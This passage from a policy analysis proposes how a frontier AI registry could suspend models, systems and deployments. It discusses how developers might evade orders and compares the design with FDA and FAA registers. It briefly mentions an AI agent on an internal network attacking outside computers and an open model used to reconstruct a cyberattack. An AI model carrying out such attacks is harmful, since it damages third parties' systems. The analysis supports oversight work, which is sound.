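2. Before a business buys access to the model, it checks the entry, much as an employer checks that a new recruit is allowed to work in the country. A business that fails to check faces a penalty.
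3. The business keeps checking for as long as it uses the model, possibly every time its software calls it.
4. Officials learn of a serious risk and suspend the entry. The warning could come from elsewhere, for example if another developer discloses a dangerous capability that this one has not yet tested for.
5. Buyers see the suspension and stop using the model. A business that carries on breaks the law, even if the developer keeps its servers running.

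Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It gives foreign developers a reason to register, because without a valid entry they lose their commercial customers in the country. The state also has less checking to do itself. In the 2023 version, Hadfield and colleagues also set removal from the registry as the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosures.

#### What the check needs

Hadfield leaves the technical design open. A live query for every call would put a heavy load on the registry. If the hypothetical developer's customers made a billion calls a day, the registry would have to answer about 11,600 queries a second for that developer alone. The queries would also reveal to the registry when each business used AI and how much.

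A better design would have the registry publish a signed list of valid entries every ten minutes. Each buyer's software would download the list and check every call against its own copy. A suspension would then reach every buyer within about ten minutes, and the registry would never see individual calls. The law would have to specify what happens if the registry goes offline. If buyers had to stop at once, a technical fault could shut down all their software, including hospitals', so buyers should be able to rely on the last list for a few hours. But an attacker could then try to delay a suspension by knocking the registry offline.

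The service must also report which registry entry applies to each answer. That is difficult when a system routes requests among several models, as Fable does. A signed identifier with each answer would help, but a dishonest provider could attach a valid identifier to answers from a suspended model. Buyers who checked the identifier would not detect this, so auditors would need to test whether identifiers match the models that produced the answers.

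The unit a registry lists determines how much a suspension disrupts. Hadfield's entries are for models, so suspending one checkpoint would cut off both the strict and the loose versions built on it. If entries were for systems, an enforcer could suspend only the loose version, and a customer could switch to the strict one and keep working.

Some uses have no commercial buyer. The hypothetical developer's own app, one of its five channels, accounts for 24 of the 120 deployments, and many of its users will be members of the public. The 2023 proposal applied the ban on unregistered models to individuals and governments as well as companies, but few people will check a registry before using a chatbot. For these deployments, officials would have to act against the developer directly.

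#### Businesses that run their own copy

Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads open weights and uses them only for its own work should have to check the registry. She says it depends on the risks of such models, and notes that open models at the time were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so did not count as frontier models. Their size is less reassuring now that Hugging Face has used an open model to reconstruct a cyberattack.

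There are good reasons to exempt internal use. The model's mistakes may harm only the business, and an inspector could enforce the duty only by looking inside private networks. But an agent on an internal network can still attack outside computers, as OpenAI's did. A reasonable compromise would be to require a check at download and a periodic check afterwards if the model can act on outside systems.

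A suspension would be a much weaker check on a downloaded copy than on a purchased service. A developer that sells access can turn off the servers if buyers don't stop using the software. Suspending a downloaded copy makes further use unlawful, but the software keeps working until somebody deletes it or turns it off.

### Ways around an order

A developer that wanted to avoid an order could rename the model, split the product, move the weights to an affiliate or publish them. How well each tactic works depends on what the order names:

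| Tactic | Order against the developer | Order against weights | Order against a system | Order against a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the model | still applies | still applies while the hash matches | may fail if it relies on the trade name | may fail if it relies on the trade name |
| Split the product | still covers the developer's own parts | still covers the model | may cover neither part | may miss the part running elsewhere |
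| Move the weights to an affiliate | may not bind the affiliate | can follow the weights if it binds new holders | needs a new addressee | misses the affiliate's new deployment |
| Publish the weights | can punish the release but not reverse it | identifies exact copies | users can remove the safeguards | reaches only operators that officials can find |

**Renaming.** The phrase quoted from Lutnick's letter contains no version number or hash. Read alone, it would probably cover a later model called Fable, even with different weights, but might not cover the same weights under an unrelated name. The best remedy is an order that lists the known names and hashes and covers any weights made from the listed ones. Otherwise a developer could escape the order by changing one bit of the file.

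This remedy relies on accurate lineage records, and a developer trying to evade an order has a strong incentive to falsify them. It could also block a genuine repair, because training a fault out of a model creates new weights from the old ones. The order should therefore let the developer show, through agreed tests, that the new version no longer has the fault.

Suppose an official orders the hypothetical developer to stop offering a system that can make payments without a person's approval. The developer could get around the order by selling the model and the payment tool as separate products, which customers would connect in a few minutes. Neither product would match the system in the order. To prevent this, officials could treat products as one system if the same company, or companies working together, supply them for use together.

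That test fails when the parts come from unconnected suppliers. For example, a customer may combine a general model with free scaffold software written by someone with no link to the model's developer. The order then has to go to the customer, so officials need a deployment entry or some other way to find the customer. A simpler kind of splitting is to close one deployment and offer the same system through another channel. In that case, an order can forbid the operator to offer the system anywhere until it fixes the fault.

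If a developer moves a finished model's weights to an affiliate, the affiliate may not have to register in New York. A fine against the developer would not stop the affiliate from running the model, and it might be hard to collect if the developer had also moved its money.

The best remedy here is an entry for the weights that stays in force when the owner changes. The developer would have to report a planned transfer, the recipient would have to take over the entry, and any suspension would still apply. Officials can also restrict the transfer. The letter about Fable required a licence for exports and for transfers within a country, so moving the weights to a foreign affiliate would have needed permission.

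But a domestic order may have no effect on a foreign affiliate that already has the weights. Hadfield's duty to check would still stop law-abiding domestic businesses from buying the affiliate's service, but customers abroad could keep buying it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it by turning it off. After the company publishes the weights, it can stop offering the download, and other hosting sites can search for files with the same hash, but it can't delete the copies people already have. If 10,000 businesses had downloaded the model and 95 per cent obeyed a recall, 500 would still be running it. A recall could also alert criminals that the model is worth keeping.

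Enforcement therefore has to come mostly before release. A registry could require developers to give notice, say 60 days before publishing frontier weights, so that officials could test the model and object. A developer could also first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, while it can still withdraw it. An emergency order against a closed model should prohibit publishing or transferring the weights as well as offering the service. Otherwise, the developer could respond to the shutdown by giving the model away.

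A waiting period delays researchers and small businesses that depend on open models, and a dangerous ability may come to light only after the period has ended. The waiting period also would not stop a foreign developer from publishing weights on a server in its own country, or a thief from leaking them. Officials could still use the hash to warn the businesses running the model, and the lineage records to find registered models built from it.

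## Combining the units in linked records

A registry can hold several kinds of entry. If each entry has its own number and refers to the one above it, an official who starts with a live service can follow the references to its settings, its weights and the company responsible. But every extra level adds filing and entries that can go out of date, so a designer should add a level only if someone will need it to make a decision.

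### Choosing the levels

A designer can work through five steps for each decision:

1. Name the decision the registry must support. "Understand frontier AI" is too vague, while "stop public use of a faulty safeguard setting within a day" is specific enough.
2. Find the smallest unit that the decision has to single out.
3. Identify who knows the facts about that unit and can file them truthfully.
4. Estimate the number of updates a year, and use a broader unit or a range of settings if there would be too many.
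5. Link the entry to a legal person who can receive an order and be held to it.

Suppose officials want to be able to stop the hypothetical developer's looser safeguard setting without affecting the strict one. Both settings run on the same weights, so they would need entries for systems. The developer controls the safeguards and can describe them truthfully. If all 24 systems changed monthly, exact entries would need 288 updates a year, which is a good reason to register a range of settings instead. Each entry would include the developer's registration number, so officials would know where to send the order.

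The steps can also show that a registry is the wrong tool. To warn every business running a downloaded copy of a checkpoint, officials would need an entry for each copy. The developer can't file these because it doesn't know who has the files, and many of the businesses won't have heard of the registry. Officials would do better to publish the checkpoint's hashes with the warning, so businesses can check their own copies.

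### Medical devices

US medical device rules already combine several units. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Who must register and submit a device list?*, the FDA assigns one number to the owner or operator, another to each establishment and a third to each device listing. If a company makes a pump at one plant and repackages it at another, the pump's listing includes both plants' registration numbers and what each plant does. If the company had to apply for the FDA's permission to sell the pump, the listing also includes the application number.

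The duty to register covers manufacturers and companies that write a device's specifications, sterilise it for someone else, relabel it or import it, but not wholesale distributors that leave it unchanged. An AI registry could similarly require a company that fine-tunes a model to register, but not a reseller that only passes on access.

The FDA assigns one listing number to everything a company sells under the same application, or one per product code for simpler devices that need no application. A listing therefore does not identify an individual pump, or even a single version. A separate database holds more detail, including models and versions, under what McKernon and colleagues call unique device identifiers.

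This approach is harder to apply to AI for three reasons. The establishment matters for a pump because each one has to be made there, but anyone with a copy of the weights can copy them in minutes on any suitable server. The FDA can group devices by application because its staff have reviewed the applications, but frontier AI has no such review. The deadlines are too long. A company has 30 days to report a change in its registration details, but can leave most changes to its listings until an annual review between October and December. By then, the hypothetical developer's systems could have changed 288 times.

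### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, registers each individual aircraft and separately certifies airlines. These records depend on one another. The FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010) explains that an aircraft must be registered before it can receive an airworthiness certificate and needs both documents to fly.

The link between a design and its individual aircraft is especially useful when the design has a fault. The FAA uses the register to send safety instructions to the owners of affected aircraft, and manufacturers use it to send their own safety notices. A registry could be used in the same way to warn those operating a faulty AI system.

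The comparison is weaker for individual aircraft. Each one is a single object with its own registration number, and building another takes a factory. Copies of a weight file are identical and can run in many places at once, so an AI registry has to identify a deployment by its operator and purpose. An aircraft's design also stays much the same for years, while a developer can change a system prompt several times in a day. Grounding an aircraft takes it out of use, but shutting down one copy of a model leaves the others running.

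### A linked record for the hypothetical developer

The hypothetical developer's record could have four levels. The table shows one chain through these levels, from the company (D-1) to a deployment on a cloud marketplace (P-68). The deadlines are suggestions.

| Level and number | Fields | Filer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, D-1 | legal and trade names, owners, affiliates, emergency contacts, agent for legal papers | the developer | 30 days after a change; confirm every year |
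| Weights, W-7 | hash, parents' hashes, what was done to them, compute for this step and in total, format tested, current owner, dates in use | whoever produced the files, then any new owner | before first use, including internal use; before any transfer |
| System, S-14 | numbers of all weights used, safeguards, prompt, scaffold, tools, routing, computing limit, test results | whoever controls the settings | before a planned change; within 24 hours after an urgent fix |
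| Deployment, P-68 | system number, operator, purpose, kinds of user, network names, who keeps the logs, start and end dates | the operator | before launch; 7 days after a change; confirm every six months |

W-7 is the developer's third checkpoint in the first of its three formats. S-14 runs those weights with the looser safeguards, and P-68 is one of the five channels that offer S-14. The cloud company files P-68 because it runs the servers and knows their network names.

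The weights' number should not contain the developer's number, because the weights must keep the same number if the developer sells them. The registry should also keep the previous owner's name and the date of the sale, so officials can find out who owned the weights on the day of an incident.

Officials can also use the references to see how far a fault extends. If they suspend S-14, the registry can immediately notify the operators of P-66 to P-70, the five channels that offer it. A fault in the third checkpoint's training is more serious because the developer trained the fourth checkpoint from the third. The lineage fields link W-7 to five other weight files, so officials would have six files and 60 deployments to check.

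Most of the record should stay confidential, as in McKernon and colleagues' plan. The public needs to see only the developer's name, whether a given number is valid, and perhaps the hashes.

### Three designs compared

The full record would have 1 + 12 + 24 + 120 = 157 entries. A smaller design could leave out the deployments and replace the 24 systems with four ranges of settings, for a total of 1 + 12 + 4 = 17 entries. Each range would cover six systems by allowing either of two checkpoints, in any of the three formats, under one safeguard setting. The smallest design is an entry for the developer with a list of its models.

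| Design | Entries | Updates a year | What officials still couldn't trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and a list of models | 1, listing four checkpoints | about 4 | the weight file, the safeguards and the operator |
| Developer, weights and ranges | 17 | up to 24 | the operator, the purpose and the exact settings on a given day |
| Full chain | 157 | about 408 | the customer or agent behind a request, and unregistered copies |

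The figure of 408 assumes that each system changes monthly and each deployment entry once a year. Using ranges would reduce the full chain to 137 entries and at most 144 updates.

Suppose an investigator has a fraudulent email and, from server records, the hash of the weights and the safeguard setting that produced it. A list of model names would leave all 120 deployments as candidates. With entries for weights and ranges, she could narrow them to the five channels offering that system, but she would have to ask the developer for the operators' names. The full chain would give her those five names, but she would still need the operators' logs to find out which of them was involved.

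The middle design gives her most of the benefit with about a ninth of the entries. It would be much less useful if the developer didn't know who the operators were, or if the deployment was internal and nobody outside had heard of it.

### The cost to small firms

A flat fee is hardest on the smallest companies. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, puts the annual fee for registering a medical device establishment at $11,423 for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up 23.1 per cent on the year before. A start-up taking in $500,000 would spend more than 2 per cent of its revenue on the fee. According to the FDA's *Device Registration and Listing*, some small businesses in financial hardship can have the fee waived, but not for their first registration.

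Staff time may cost more than the fee. Aircraft owners told the FAA that outside lawyers would charge at least $350 an hour to review their filings. If a lawyer spent 15 minutes on each of the hypothetical developer's 157 entries, the bill would be about $13,700, a small sum for a frontier developer.

The burden of filing is a more serious objection to deployment entries because thousands of ordinary businesses might have to file. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from many businesses whose AI systems affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that its wording was so broad that an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. A deployment registry with equally broad filing rules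 would have the same problem. Exempting customers who stay within their supplier's registered range would avoid most of it.

Heavy duties can also lead companies to work around the rules. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on regulating frontier AI in 2023, note that some US bank customers split large payments because banks must report transactions above $10,000. A developer might similarly divide its training runs or products to stay below a threshold. Automatic filing reduces this incentive because an extra entry then takes almost no work.

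### Stale entries

The aircraft register shows the risk of relying on people to report changes. Aircraft owners had long been required to tell the FAA when they sold or scrapped an aircraft or moved house, but many didn't. By 2010 the agency estimated that about a third of its 357,000 records were inaccurate.

The FAA had tried sending owners a report form if three years passed without certain registration activity. The form told them they needn't return it if nothing had changed, so officials couldn't distinguish a contented owner from a dead one. When the agency tried to revoke registrations, many of its letters came back as undeliverable. It decided that registrations should expire unless owners renewed them, and compared three intervals:

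| Rule | Projected error rate | Inaccurate records | Cost over 20 years (2007 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system, without expiry | 36.5% | 132,100 | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every seven years | 21.7% | 68,900 | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every five years | 12.5% | 37,600 | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every three years | 5.7% | 18,800 | $29.9 million |

The agency chose three years. This cost about $1.1 million a year more than seven years would have and resulted in 50,100 fewer inaccurate records, or roughly $22 a year for each inaccurate record avoided.

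AVweb's *FAA Extends Aircraft Re-Registration Period* reports that owners' groups thought renewing every three years was too burdensome and persuaded Congress to require a longer interval for non-commercial aircraft. The FAA's *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2023) confirms the change to seven years for all aircraft. The agency's 2010 projections suggest that errors will rise as a result, though it made them before cleaning up the register.

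An AI registry should also make entries expire, at intervals that suit each level. A hash never goes out of date, so the weights' entry mainly needs accurate dates of use and a current owner. Deployments change much faster, so the operator's software could send a signed message each day confirming that the service was still running the registered system, and the registry could mark the entry "unconfirmed" after a week without a message. A person would still have to confirm the purpose and users every six months, because software can't detect when an employee starts using a tool for something new.

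A missed renewal should not automatically shut down a service. Airlines and other commercial operators worried that paperwork errors would ground their flights, and a hospital could reasonably have the same worry about its AI. The FDA offers a useful model. When an establishment misses the filing deadline, the agency gives it a "failed to register" status and may remove it from the agency's website until it files.

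### A target for thieves

A central register could help an attacker decide what to steal and where to find it. McKernon and colleagues list data centre locations and the names of people with access to models among the facts that could invite theft or sabotage. Toner and Fist add that publicising a company's security practices could make it more vulnerable. Neither gives an example of a thief using a registry this way, but the concern is sensible.

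A data breach becomes more serious with each level the registry links. A stolen list of developers would reveal little that wasn't already public, but the full set of linked records would show which servers ran the most capable weights with the weakest safeguards, for every company in the country.

The registry could reduce this risk by storing less information. It could store the hash of a prompt or test report and the name of the person who keeps the original and must produce it on request. Network names could go in a separate database that only incident investigators could search. But officials would then depend on the company to answer quickly, so the law should set a deadline of hours for emergencies and require a second contact in case the first is unavailable.

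### Rules that fix the wrong categories

A legislature that defines "model" or "system" too early may have to keep that definition for years. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of how quickly this can go wrong. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the usual view was that initial training used about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. After OpenAI released o1, observers put later training at 10 to 20 per cent of the total and expected its share to rise.

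The safest fields are those that will keep the same meaning whatever developers build next, such as a hash, a parent's hash, a date and the name of whoever controls the files. Labels such as "frontier" or "high-risk" should be separate fields that the regulator can revise without asking everyone to register again. Under the medical device rules, registering or listing a product is not an admission that it legally counts as a device. With the same protection, an AI developer that was unsure whether a model was covered could register it and still dispute coverage later.

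Hadfield accepts that the original threshold may prove wrong and expects a registry to help officials discover this, for instance if smaller models turn out to need regulation. That is a good argument for starting early, and also a reason to let the regulator add or drop fields by rule while the legislature decides only who must register and why.

### A light registry, rules for firms, or finer records

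McKernon and colleagues want a registry to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. They rejected the quarterly reporting that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, because it would put constant pressure on developers for little extra safety information. They thought annual updates would be too slow, and settled on twice a year.

Six months is reasonable for written reports but far too long for identifying weights. The hypothetical developer releases a new checkpoint about every three months, so an entry could be two checkpoints behind. Filing hashes automatically would solve this without adding to the written reports.

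Ball and Ramakrishnan would place any rules about models inside a wider set of rules for the company. Their example is a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. The law could require every publicly available model to have a current spec and let the developer decide whether to write a single spec for all its models or several specs.

A registry can borrow this idea. The law could require every weight file in use to appear in some entry, but let developers group the files as they liked. Developers that met the company-level trigger would have to file, and officials could use the hashes to identify exactly which files each entry covered.

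Their concern about officials' limited time and expertise is harder to answer. With ten frontier companies like the hypothetical developer, the middle design would produce 170 entries, which a small team could read. The full chain would produce 1,570, and many more if customers' applications counted. Finer records are worth having only if officials can search them by number when something happens, instead of reading them all in advance.

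The best design for now is probably the middle one, with short deployment entries added for internal use and outside testers, because outsiders are least likely to know about these deployments. The hypothetical developer's unreleased fifth checkpoint, with its three internal tools and six testers, would then have nine deployment entries in addition to the entries for the checkpoint itself.

### An order of introduction

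Toner and Fist judged in 2023 that policies to give the government better information about frontier AI were ready to put into practice, and suggested a registry as one option. They thought requirements for security, testing and risk management needed more time, with security the closest to ready. Developers would first report which tests they ran, and regulators would turn those tests into requirements as methods improved.

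A registry could follow a similar order, starting with developers and the automatic filing of hashes and lineage for every set of weights they use, including internally. Entries for internal use and outside testing could follow within months, because few organizations would have to file them and the intrusion at Hugging Face is already strong evidence that officials need to know about these deployments.

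Declared ranges of settings would come next. Claude Fable 5 and Grok have shown that the parts around the weights can matter, but it's less clear how often officials would use the information. During the first year, they could count the incidents and orders in which one hash covered both a faulty product and a sound one. If they repeatedly had to ask developers for the settings, they should add the ranges. Before moving from declared ranges to approved ones, they could reasonably require that independent laboratories testing the same system get similar results, and that systems within an approved range rarely cause the problems the tests were meant to catch.

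The registry should add customers' deployments last, starting with one or two dangerous uses. Before extending the duty to other uses, officials could run a drill in which they receive 50 outputs from known services and try to find the operator of each, with and without the deployment entries. The extra filing would be justified if the entries cut the search from days to hours, but not if using the developers' logs were just as quick.

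At each stage, officials should check the existing entries before adding more. The 5.7 per cent error rate that the FAA projected for renewal every three years is a reasonable limit. Officials could check every entry at the early levels, where there would be few. For deployments, a random sample of 400 would measure an error rate of about 5 per cent to within roughly 2 percentage points. The regulator should also record which fields officials use and, after two or three years, drop any that nobody has needed.
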